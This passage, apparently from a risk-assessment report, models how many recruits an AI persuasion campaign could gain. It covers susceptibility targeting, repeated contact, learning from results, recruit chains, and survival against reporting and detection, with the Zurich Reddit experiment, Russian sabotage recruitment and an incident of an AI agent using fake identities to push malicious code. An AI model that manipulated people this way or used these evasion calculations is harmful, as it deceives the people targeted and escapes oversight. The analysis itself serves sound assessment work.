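The intermediate populations from the discussion of susceptibility fall between these limits. If the most susceptible 1% of people account for 22% of acceptances, a campaign that talked only to them would have 22 times the average acceptance rate. The phishing data suggest a much smaller gain. The most susceptible tenth of employees would make about a third of the clicks, so a campaign that perfectly identified and targeted only them would raise the rate about threefold.

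All these figures are upper limits, because they assume the campaign knows each person's acceptance probability exactly. If willingness were very unevenly spread but impossible to predict, a campaign would do no better in its first round with population B than with population A.

Predicting who will agree is probably difficult. Herley describes a Catch-22 in which a very accurate screen is most necessary when willing people are rare, but building one might take hundreds of examples of willing people, who are then hard to find. Cheap conversations make these examples affordable, but they can still be hard to get. To collect 200 when 1 person in 1,000 is willing, a campaign would need about 200,000 conversations, at a cost of around $3,000 in computing. If 1 in 100,000 is willing, it would need 20 million conversations, and at a reply rate of 0.9% it would have to contact more than two billion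 people.

The screen could instead be trained on examples from an easier request, such as signing a petition. But susceptibility depends partly on the request, as the university phishing data suggested, so that screen might not find people who would accept a risky request.

### People who select themselves

A campaign does not have to predict who is willing if people reveal it themselves. Herley's scammer knows nothing about the recipients and cannot see which of them are gullible, so the scammer relies on them to sort themselves by whether they reply to the opening e-mail.

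Replying to a message works like any other screen. In the earlier example, where willing people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, replying had a sensitivity of 2.65% and a false-positive rate of 0.88%. The share who would accept rose from 1% of everyone messaged to 2.9% of those who replied, but more than 97% of the willing people never replied. This self-selection is enough for a plan that needs only a few willing people, but doesn't help one that needs most of them.

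Self-selection can work even in population A, where screening in advance gains nothing. If a person's willingness depends on the day, no record of their past will reveal it, but they may be more likely to reply on days when they would accept. A reply would then be evidence of willingness that the campaign couldn't have had when it drew up its list.

Screening by who replies can also select a group less likely to accept than the general population, because scambaiters, researchers and journalists reply too. This happens if enough of them reply to make the reply rate higher among unwilling people than among willing ones.

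An assessor also has to avoid counting self-selection twice. An acceptance share measured among people who answered a stranger's message already includes the effect of their choosing to answer, so it shouldn't be multiplied by a further gain for self-selection. A separate screen applied afterwards can raise the share, but probably by less than it would on its own. In the example, applying the screen with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate to the 9,000 people who replied would raise the acceptance share from 2.9% to about 27%, assuming it sorts repliers as well as it sorts everybody else. The increase would be smaller if the screen relies on the same traits that made people answer, because most of that sorting has already happened.

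## Repeated and adaptive contact

In most of the calculations so far, each person has one chance to agree. But a campaign can go back to people who refused and change its approach as it learns which conversations succeed. Its recruits may also bring in other people. Each of these raises the total number of recruits, and each has a simple formula that is easy to misapply.

### The chance of at least one yes

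Someone who accepts with probability *p* refuses with probability 1 − p. If contacts are independent, the chance of refusing all *k* of them is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With an acceptance probability of 1% and ten contacts, this gives 9.6%. Adding the ten 1% chances would give 10%, but would count anyone who would accept twice as two people.

The formula is correct for one person whose acceptance probability is known and constant. Assessors usually know only the average for a population, and using it in the formula is correct only if everyone is equally susceptible, as in population A. The table repeats the calculation for the populations from the discussion of susceptibility, which all average 1%.

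| Population | Accept at least once in 10 contacts | In 100 contacts | Chance that someone who has refused 10 times accepts the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6% | 63% | 1% |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | 9.2% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 7.0% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Beta, a = 0.01, b = 0.99 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0% |

For the beta distributions, the chance of refusing all *k* contacts is the product of (*b* + *i*)/(*a* + *b* + *i*) over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1. The last column is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*).

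The last column explains the others. After each round, the people most likely to agree have already done so, and those who remain were less willing from the start. In the population with a = 0.1, someone who has refused ten times is half as likely to accept as a person picked at random at the start, even though refusing hasn't made anyone less willing.

For any spread of susceptibility, the share of people recruited lies between the average acceptance probability and the result of the formula. If the average is 1%, ten contacts will therefore recruit between 1% and 9.6% of people, provided that earlier contacts don't change how people respond to later ones.

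If there are new people to approach, contacting them recruits more people on average than contacting the same people again. When a million different people are contacted once each, an average of 10,000 accept in every population. When 100,000 people are contacted ten times each, about 9,600 accept in A, 7,000 in the population with a = 0.1 and 1,000 in B.

How susceptibility is spread hardly matters for a single round with strangers, but it largely determines how safe a small group is from a persistent campaign. This is important when a plan needs someone from a short list. If 30 people have the access a plan requires, and they are as willing on average as everyone else, contacting each of them once gives a 26% chance that at least one accepts. Contacting each of them ten times would raise that chance to 95% in A, 89% in the population with a = 0.1 and 59% in the one with a = 0.01, but would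 leave it at 26% in B.

### Eight months of phishing e-mails

Simulated phishing is one way to test the formula. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Each month for eight months, the organisation sent employees one of ten fake phishing e-mails and recorded who clicked on the link.

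The least effective e-mail fooled 1.8% of its recipients and the most effective fooled 30.8%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

The average click rate, weighted by each e-mail's number of recipients, was about 12.7%, and the average employee received about 7.5 e-mails. The next table compares the published results with two calculations from these averages. One assumes that everyone is equally susceptible, and the other assumes that susceptibility follows a beta distribution with *a* of about 1.8 and *b* of about 12.2, chosen to match the first row.

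| Employees who clicked | If everyone were equally susceptible | Beta distribution | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | 64% | 56% | 56.0% |
| At least twice | 24% | 25% | 25.9% |
| At least three times | 6% | 10% | 9.8% |
| At least four times | 1% | 3% | 3.5% |

The simple formula overestimates how many people clicked at least once and underestimates how many clicked repeatedly. The beta distribution fits all four rows fairly well, although it was chosen using only the first. A distribution of similar shape fits the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, which took place at a company where people clicked less than half as often.

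Some people in both organisations were more susceptible than others, but susceptibility was not nearly concentrated enough to make repetition useless. Ho and colleagues report that hundreds of employees avoided seven e-mails and then clicked on the eighth. The beta distribution implies roughly 750 such people. It also implies that someone who has avoided seven e-mails has an 8.5% chance of clicking on the next, two-thirds of the overall average.

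An assessor who had seen only the first month's 9.7% click rate might have predicted the total correctly, since that rate repeated eight times gives 56%, exactly what happened. But the prediction would have been right only because two errors happened to cancel. The later e-mails were more effective on average, which raised the total, and employees differed in susceptibility, which lowered it.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) provides a smaller check. More than 1,300 employees received over 13,000 simulated phishing e-mails, or about ten each. At least 35.5% of the employees fell for one, and about 70% of those people never did so again. If everyone had been equally susceptible, about 81% of those fooled would have been fooled only once. The difference again suggests that susceptibility varies moderately between people.

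These studies probably show repetition at its most effective. The San Diego employees received a different e-mail nearly every month, so someone who ignored a message about a parking fine might still open one about holidays. A campaign that repeats the same request gives people fewer new reasons to agree. The employees also had no reason to connect the e-mails, whereas someone who hears from the same AI ten times will connect its messages.

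### Trust built over days

The formula assumes that earlier contacts have no effect on later ones. If they do, each contact needs its own probability:

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of being won over at the first contact. Ten contacts win over 4.4% of people if each one makes the next acceptance a fifth less likely, and 23% if each makes it a fifth more likely. Whether people become more trusting or more wary can therefore matter more than how much susceptibility varies between people.

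A campaign might also spend several conversations building trust before making a single request. If everyone is equally susceptible and each request has a 1% chance of being accepted, seven separate requests would win over 6.8% of people. A week of conversation that ends in one request would win over more people only if that request had more than a 6.8% chance of being accepted.

Gressel and colleagues tested such a week in an experiment modelled on the trust-building stage of romance scams. Each participant had platonic text conversations with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

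Participants complied with the AI's request 46% of the time and with the human's 18% of the time. They also reported more trust in the AI overall and sent it most of their messages.

Only 22 people remained in the experiment after ten of the 32 who enrolled withdrew. The percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. With ten out of 22, the true rate of compliance with the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference between the partners as significant, but on a standard exact test for paired results, ten against four would be significant at the usual threshold only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's.

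The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have wanted one app more than the other. The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have more experience and stronger motives, which would make these partners a weak human comparison.

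The most important gap for estimating recruits is that nobody received the request on the first day. Installing a free app is a small favour, and many participants might have agreed at once. The experiment compares two partners after a week of conversation but doesn't measure how much the week added. The 46% also applies to people whom the researchers had told to keep talking. Counting the ten who withdrew as refusals would lower it to about 31%, and outside a study many more people would probably stop replying.

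In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed a much larger group for longer. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

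At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. But people's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Much of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model.

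The measure closest to acceptance was reliance, which included acting on the model's advice. Warm versions raised it by 2.7 points. Participants assigned to discuss personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss politics in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. So some forms of attachment can grow while the conversations become less enjoyable. However, the models made no requests, and acting on advice about one's own life is different from doing something for the adviser. Reliance might make people more likely to accept a request, but this experiment didn't measure that effect.

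### Wariness after repeated persuasion

In some experiments, people become harder to persuade as the experiment goes on. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for one answer to each question. The partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for persuading them, argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

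Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 points at the first question but shrank by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. A second model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points ahead of the humans, and its lead shrank by about 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders did not become less successful over time.

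Deception seems to explain much of the decline. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for a wrong answer, but the fall was too small to distinguish from zero when it argued for the right one. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. There was no comparable drop when the persuader was human.

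These analyses were exploratory, and people who recognise one false argument may be harder to persuade in general. But that would presumably have produced a drop with human persuaders too. Something about the AI's behaviour seems to have made people discount it after they recognised a false argument. Its repetitive style could also explain the drop. The researchers used a language model to count repeated rhetorical patterns and found 5.3 per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans.

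The ten questions came in a single session with one partner, so people could easily compare the partner's claims. They also had a financial reason to detect errors. A campaign that contacts people months apart, or under different names, would make its claims harder to compare. An honest request might also provoke little of this wariness.

Experience at work may also make people more careful. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attempts, so they were at least three times as susceptible as their colleagues. Regular practice could explain the difference, but newcomers also don't know what their employer's genuine e-mails look like, and some of the most susceptible people may leave. In San Diego, where researchers compared trained employees with an untrained control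 group, training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

A campaign can repeat contact only with people who keep taking part. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) asked Italian adults to have four weekly conversations with the same AI model. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 (31%) completed all four. The researchers recorded 5,214 conversations, about two per person instead of four. An assessor who sets *k* to the number of contacts a campaign plans will therefore overestimate its yield. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, however, 89% of participants completed the four weeks, so retention can vary widely even between studies.

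### Learning from the results

An AI system that holds thousands of conversations can try several approaches, record which ones lead people to accept, and use those more often. Coordinated copies could pool their results. The gain depends on how much the approaches differ in effectiveness and how soon the system sees the outcome.

A campaign can benefit from learning which approach works best only if some approaches work better than others. In the study of 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight persuasion strategies. The best strategy shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A campaign that started with the basic instruction and discovered the best strategy would shift opinions 27% more. The phishing e-mails in San Diego differed much more. Always sending the strongest one would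 have raised the average click rate from 12.7% to 30.8%, at least until people recognised it. The differences were also hard to predict, since two e-mails about employee benefits had click rates of 7.6% and 30.8%.

The same limit may explain why training for persuasion helped commercial models less than open-source ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were more alike, so the scoring model had fewer distinct replies to choose from.

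Feedback did little to make human experts more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with human persuaders, they gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool showed how far each of the debaters' earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

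Each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from. That is far too few to identify small differences, and the problem is worse when acceptances are rare. Suppose one approach has an acceptance rate of 1% and another 1.5%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of conversations needed for each approach:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

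The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The next table applies the formula to three pairs of rates. In each pair, the better approach gets 50% more acceptances.

| Acceptance rates | Conversations per approach |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 94 |
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,750 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | About 78,000 |

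In the middle row, the two approaches together need about 15,500 conversations. At 1.5 cents each, the figure from the marketplace-scam experiment, computing would cost about $230. But with a reply rate of 0.9%, the campaign would have to contact 1.7 million people. The campaign in the earlier worked example had 9,000 conversations, too few to run the test.

It would not need to, however, because the formula is meant for researchers who want to be confident in a conclusion, while a campaign only has to choose the better approach more often than not. After 1,000 conversations with each, the 1.5% approach would already be ahead about four times in five. If the campaign then used whichever approach was ahead for its remaining 7,000 conversations, it would get about 124 acceptances on average. Splitting all 9,000 evenly would give 112, and knowing the better approach from the start would give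 135. Learning therefore adds about 11% over an even split in this case, much less than the 50% difference between the approaches.

The benefit grows with the size of the campaign, because the initial test takes up a smaller share of the conversations. It also grows when the approaches differ more in their persuasion rates. A twofold or threefold difference would show up much sooner, so a system is likely to find the largest improvements first.

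Slow outcomes limit how many times a system can revise its approach. An acceptance is visible immediately, but follow-through may take weeks. If each attempt involves a week of trust-building, a system can run thousands in parallel but can revise its approach only four times in a month.

A system that learns only from acceptances may also choose the approach that yields fewer recruits. Suppose one approach gets 1.5% of people to agree but only 15% of them follow through, while another gets 1% to agree and 30% of them follow through. Per 10,000 conversations, the first yields about 22 recruits and the second 30, but the system would choose the first. Learning from follow-through would avoid this mistake but require more data. If 30% of those who agreed followed through under both approaches, telling acceptance rates of 1% and 1.5% apart would take about 26,000 conversations per approach by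 counting recruits, compared with 7,750 by counting acceptances.

Because of learning, a campaign's early results may understate what it achieves later. Based on the tests, a plausible correction might range from raising the estimate by about a quarter for strategies of political argument to more than doubling it for messages that only ask for a click.

### Recruits who bring in others

Recruits might persuade their friends or colleagues to join. Let *m* be the average number of further recruits that each recruit brings in. An initial group of *N* people then brings in N × m others, who bring in N × m² more, and so on. Mathematicians call this a branching process. If *m* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the expected total is

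total recruits = N / (1 − m)

With the 27 recruits from the worked example, the total is about 34 if *m* is 0.2, 54 if it is 0.5 and 270 if it is 0.9. When *m* is close to 1, small errors in it have a large effect on the total. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 540.

The formula no longer applies when *m* is above 1, because each generation tends to be larger than the last. If *m* is 1.5, the tenth generation after the original 27 would contain about 1,560 people. A chain that starts with a single recruit could still die out early, because that person might bring in nobody. If the number of people each recruit brings in follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, such a chain dies out about 42% of the time. With 27 independent starting points, the chance that every chain dies out is negligible.

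Growth stops when the campaign runs out of willing people. Suppose that only 10,000 people would ever agree, and that recruits approach them at random. Once a third of them have joined, a third of the approaches that would have succeeded reach people who are already recruits. This lowers the effective value of *m* from 1.5 to 1, and later generations shrink. In practice this could happen sooner, because friends tend to know the same people.

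The value of *m* can itself be broken down like the original estimate:

m = people each recruit asks × share who accept × share who follow through

If 1% accept and 30% follow through, each recruit would have to ask about 333 people for *m* to reach 1. Few volunteers would do that. If 20% of friends accepted because they trusted the person asking, 17 requests per recruit would be enough. Both figures assume that recruits are willing to ask. Someone who has agreed to something risky or embarrassing has good reason to tell nobody, while someone who has signed a petition may be happy to share it. *m* is therefore likely to be highest for the easiest requests.

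The experiments described so far don't measure *m*, because people took part individually and researchers didn't count anyone the participants brought in. The closest evidence is the online post about users who believed they had awakened a personality in their chatbot. Some of these users tried to bring in others, but the post doesn't establish how many people joined as a result, and an average calculated from its hand-picked cases would probably be too high.

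Measuring *m* properly would require following a complete group of recruits, including those who brought in nobody, and recording who introduced each new person. Researchers would also have to separate people introduced by recruits from people who joined because the AI approached them directly. Otherwise, a campaign that grew only because it sent more messages could appear to be spreading on its own. Without such data, an assessor can set *m* to zero for a secret or risky request and test how much the answer changes at 0.2 or 0.5. Those values add 25% and 100% to the total, which is usually less than the uncertainty in the acceptance share.

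## Reporting, refusal and drop-out in large campaigns

Going back to the same people, or having recruits ask their friends, also gives people more chances to report the campaign. In a single conversation, the worst outcome for the AI is usually a refusal, but in a campaign one report can stop all later conversations. The product formula leaves out this risk because it assumes that each contact is unaffected by the others.

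### How long a campaign lasts

Let *d* be the chance that a given contact leads to a report that ends the campaign. (The same letter had a different meaning in Herley's formula for scams.) If contacts happen one after another and each carries the same risk, then

chance of surviving *n* contacts = (1 − d)^n

If *d* is 0.1%, a campaign has a 90% chance of surviving 100 contacts, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 and about a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000.

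The expected number of recruits follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* now be the chance that a contact produces a recruit. The first contact always takes place. The second takes place only if the first did not end the campaign, which has probability 1 − d, and the third has probability (1 − d)². Adding up the chances of a recruit at each contact gives

expected recruits = p × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …] = p/d

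With *N* contacts available, the expected total is p × [1 − (1 − d)^N]/d. The number of available contacts matters only if the campaign is small enough to finish before a report is likely. In a larger campaign, the expected total is close to p/d, which does not depend on *N*.

The chance of gaining a recruit, *p*, and the chance of ending the campaign have to use the same unit, either contacts or conversations. In the earlier worked example, one contact in 37,000 produced a recruit. If one contact in 1,000 ended the campaign, it would gain 0.027 recruits on average instead of 27. But most people who ignore a message probably don't report it either. If only people who reply make reports, and one conversation in 1,000 ends the campaign, *p* should also be per conversation. It is then 1% × 30%, or 0.3%, and the campaign gains three recruits on average. The table uses these figures.

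| Conversations planned | Chance of completing them all | Expected recruits | Expected recruits if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.9 | 3 |
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 3 | 3,000 |

Beyond a few thousand conversations, greater reach adds almost nothing. A more persuasive model still helps, because doubling *p* doubles the total.

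An average of three recruits can also mislead. If each conversation produces a recruit with probability *p*, a report that ends the campaign with probability *d*, or neither, the chance of gaining at least *k* recruits is [p/(p + d)]^k. Here the chance is 75% for at least one recruit, 6% for at least ten and about 1 in 5,600 for at least thirty. For an even chance of thirty, *p* would have to be about 43 times *d*, so no more than one conversation in 14,000 could end the campaign. Reporting therefore protects much better against a plan that needs thirty helpers than against a plan that needs one.

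### When a report does not end the campaign

The formula assumes that every report leads to immediate action against the whole campaign, but often nobody acts on a report. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to a report but only one report in 20 leads to action, *d* falls to 0.005% and the expected total rises from 3 recruits to 60. If a platform instead acts only after the fifth report, the expected total is 15, because the campaign gains an average of three recruits before each report.

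A delay between the report and the shutdown matters more for an AI than for a human recruiter, because an AI can hold many conversations at once. Each conversation during that delay adds *p* to the expected total. If all 9,000 conversations in the worked example ran at the same time and finished before anyone acted, the expected total would again be 27.

A platform may also remove one account without recognising that others belong to the same campaign. If ten accounts each lasted until their own first effective report, they would gain 30 recruits in total, and the number of people available would matter again. But a developer that discovers its own model recruiting people may be able to stop every copy it hosts, whatever names the copies use.

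Automated detection lowers the expected number of recruits because a platform can notice unusual activity and end the campaign without receiving any report. If the risk of automated detection is 0.2% per conversation, the combined risk is 0.3% and the expected total falls from three recruits to one. The risk may also grow as a campaign gets larger and easier to notice, in which case planning more conversations per day could reduce the number of recruits.

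An assessor who doesn't know *d* should calculate the expected total for each plausible value and average those totals, weighted by probability, rather than put an average *d* into the formula. If *d* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the expected totals are 30 and 0.3 recruits, which average about 15, while the average *d* would give 0.6. The results differ because most of the expected recruits come from the 0.01% case, in which hardly anyone reports.

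If someone refuses but doesn't report the attempt, the campaign loses only one conversation, unless the plan depends on that person. In a July 2026 cyber test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people who did not know they were in an experiment. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

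The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the AI comments. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from earlier posts. The third version used a model trained on comments that had changed minds in the forum. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model chose the best one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content before it went online.

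| Comments | Share that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

Success meant that the original poster awarded a "delta", the forum's symbol for a comment that made someone reconsider or modify their view. A person can award one for a single good point and keep the rest of their opinion. On the earlier scale of requests by cost and risk, a delta belongs in the first row, with expressing an opinion. Deltas may also miss smaller changes of mind, as *Change My View?* (2026) notes in an analysis of older discussions from the forum.

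The human rate depends on which comments the researchers count. *ARGUS* (2026) reports 11,643 deltas and 1,017,724 comments from 2013 to 2015, a rate of 1.1% per comment. An average post drew 50 comments, so the same deltas come to 57 per 100 posts. The Zurich researchers counted only direct replies to the poster, which the forum's rules require to challenge the post, and they counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread below it. Their 3% is therefore a fairer comparison than 1.1%, but it still includes people who spent a minute on a reply. Compared only with users who had commented at least 30 times in a year, the personalised AI ranked in the 99th percentile.

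Missing data is a larger problem. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. If these were split equally among the three versions of the AI, the versions earned about 70 deltas in total. Counting every discarded post as a failure would lower the overall success rate from about 15% to 6.6%. This shows how much a success rate can depend on who remains in the data. It doesn't show that the AI's advantage was false, because the human rate would also fall under the same rule. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, also criticise the lack of controls for deleted posts, trolls and bots, and suggest that the models may sometimes have been persuading other models.

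Even a reliable rate from this forum would not apply to most campaigns. Its users have asked strangers to change their minds, so low reply rates are hardly a problem there, as they are with cold contact. *Change My View?* notes that these users choose to take part in good-faith debate and that polarising political topics are under-represented. They also expect disagreement, so a polite counterargument gives them little reason to report anyone. People who receive an uninvited request for risky help from a stranger might well report it.

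The experiment became known mainly for objections to its ethics. The people the AI tried to persuade had not consented. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. Critics also argued that the experiment had damaged the forum, since members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The researchers replied that the results would reflect real conditions only if people did not know they were talking to an AI, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

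Vivian Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Washington Post, 2025) that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish, so the results have not been peer reviewed, which is another reason to treat the 9–18% figure cautiously.

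What happened to the accounts is a useful check on the survival formula. The researchers started with 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, and the other 13 continued. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments in total, or roughly 14 a day, in a forum that the researchers said averaged 7,000 posts a day.

If every account had faced the same constant risk, a two-week survival rate of 13 in 34 would have left almost none of them after four months. The survivors must have been at lower risk, either because the accounts differed from the start or because Reddit examines new accounts more closely. The campaign also continued after the removals, whereas a single value of *d* for the whole campaign would imply that they ended it.

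The abstract states that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson said the platform had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Both statements can be true if the platform's systems found the accounts. Low suspicion among users therefore doesn't imply a low risk of detection.

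### People hired for sabotage through messaging apps

Russia's intelligence services have recruited people online for arson, vandalism and surveillance in Europe since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The recruiters are mostly human, usually offer money and sometimes use threats, so these cases can't provide a persuasion rate for AI. But they are a rare large-scale record of strangers agreeing online to harmful acts.

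Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC track known cases in Europe. By February 2026, they had found 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. The true numbers are probably higher, because many cases become public only after an investigation ends. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified who was responsible.

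The numbers are larger in Ukraine, where the security service, the SBU, says that Russia recruited 365 minors for sabotage and attacks between 2024 and 2026. They made up 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380. Digi24's *Adolescenți ucraineni recrutați de spionii ruși prin Telegram și jocuri online*, which reports these figures, also gives a much smaller count from prosecutors, who have opened cases against 45 minors since the start of the full-scale invasion. Of these, 23 have been convicted and 22 are still on trial. The SBU may count people who agreed but did nothing, or whom it stopped without charges. Treating the 365 as completed acts could therefore overestimate the number of such acts several times over.

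Arrest figures can also include people whom the state induced to act. The news outlet Mediazona counted at least 240 minors detained in Russia on terrorism and sabotage charges. Investigators allege that 205 of them agreed to commit arson for money. Russian authorities blame Ukrainian intelligence, but rights advocates say Russia's security service has used entrapment in several sabotage cases, according to The Insider's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors on terrorism and sabotage charges*.

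Money was the most important motive in the ICCT data, even for most people with pro-Russian views. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which draws on a workshop held by the British defence institute RUSI, reports offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder. Workshop participants said that recruits often don't receive what the recruiter promised. A teenager convicted of setting fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania got a used car but not the €10,000 he was expecting. Cheating recruits saves money, but it gives them a reason to talk and makes later offers less credible as such cases become known.

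None of these counts includes the people who refused. OCCRP's undercover investigation *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) comes closest to showing how many people a campaign reached. Its journalists contacted a recruiting account that had been advertised at least eight times in a year by a channel with 550,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram. Nobody outside the operation knows how many subscribers saw the advertisements, wrote to the account or agreed to anything, and investigators have not linked the account to a specific act. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security research centre, called this kind of recruitment "trash fishing" because its success rate is so low, but added that it costs very little.

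The 172 known perpetrators could have come from 17,200 people who received a request, a success rate of 1%, or from 17.2 million, a rate of 0.001%. The published figures are consistent with both. They show that it is possible to recruit hundreds of people for harmful acts through online contact, but not how many contacts that takes.

These campaigns have also survived wide exposure. The advertisements reached a large audience for a year, and Telegram restricted the channels only after the journalists asked for comment. The company said no EU authority had officially notified it. Arrests did not stop the recruitment either. A German security source told OCCRP that low-level agents often don't know whom they are working for, so an arrested recruit may be unable to expose the rest of the operation. For the campaign as a whole, *d* appears to have been very small. A campaign whose recruiters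 are sheltered by a state can survive reports that would end one dependent on a single company's AI service.

Exposure still seems to have hurt Russia's recruitment. Poland's internal security service has seen Russia shift from individual recruits to "professional" networks, according to an Associated Press report (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026). In 2024, Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that the criminals Russia hired were unreliable and that the authorities usually caught them.

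The cases also give some evidence of how many others each recruit brings in. About 90% of the perpetrators in the ICCT data acted with at least one other person, and friends played an important part in recruiting young people. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Dylan Earl, who organised an arson attack on a London warehouse, recruited four other men, an average of 0.8 further recruits per person in that group of five. This is one case that came to light, and handlers may have assembled some of the other groups themselves. Still, an assessor should be careful about assuming that recruits will bring in no one else merely because a request is secret or dangerous.

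### From agreement to act

Some experiments already account for follow-through, the share of people who do what they agreed to. The AISI petition study counted only people who completed the form, so multiplying its signing rate by a follow-through rate would count the same losses twice. The Google DeepMind petition figures count people who agreed to sign, so they still need to be multiplied by a follow-through rate.

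For sabotage, the nearest available figure comes from the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report. According to the German broadcaster DW, it covered 110 acts and attempts up to July 2025, of which perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. That would be a completion rate of 81%. However, the researchers warned that the true number of foiled plots was probably much higher, because intelligence services don't always disclose them. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, which would put the rate below 50%.

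Neither figure measures follow-through as defined here, because both count only plots that were discovered. People who agree, change their minds and stop replying usually leave no public record. If there were three such abandoned agreements for every known act or attempt, the 81% would fall to 20%. These cases therefore don't show whether the 30% in the earlier worked example is too high or too low.

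People who do act may still not do what the recruiter wanted. One pair of saboteurs travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment but failed to set it alight. Earl reportedly lost part of his £9,000 payment because he had not waited for final confirmation. An assessor has to decide whether such cases count as follow-through. A failed attempt may be enough if the aim is fear or disruption, as the RUSI workshop participants stressed, but not if the plan needs one particular task done correctly.

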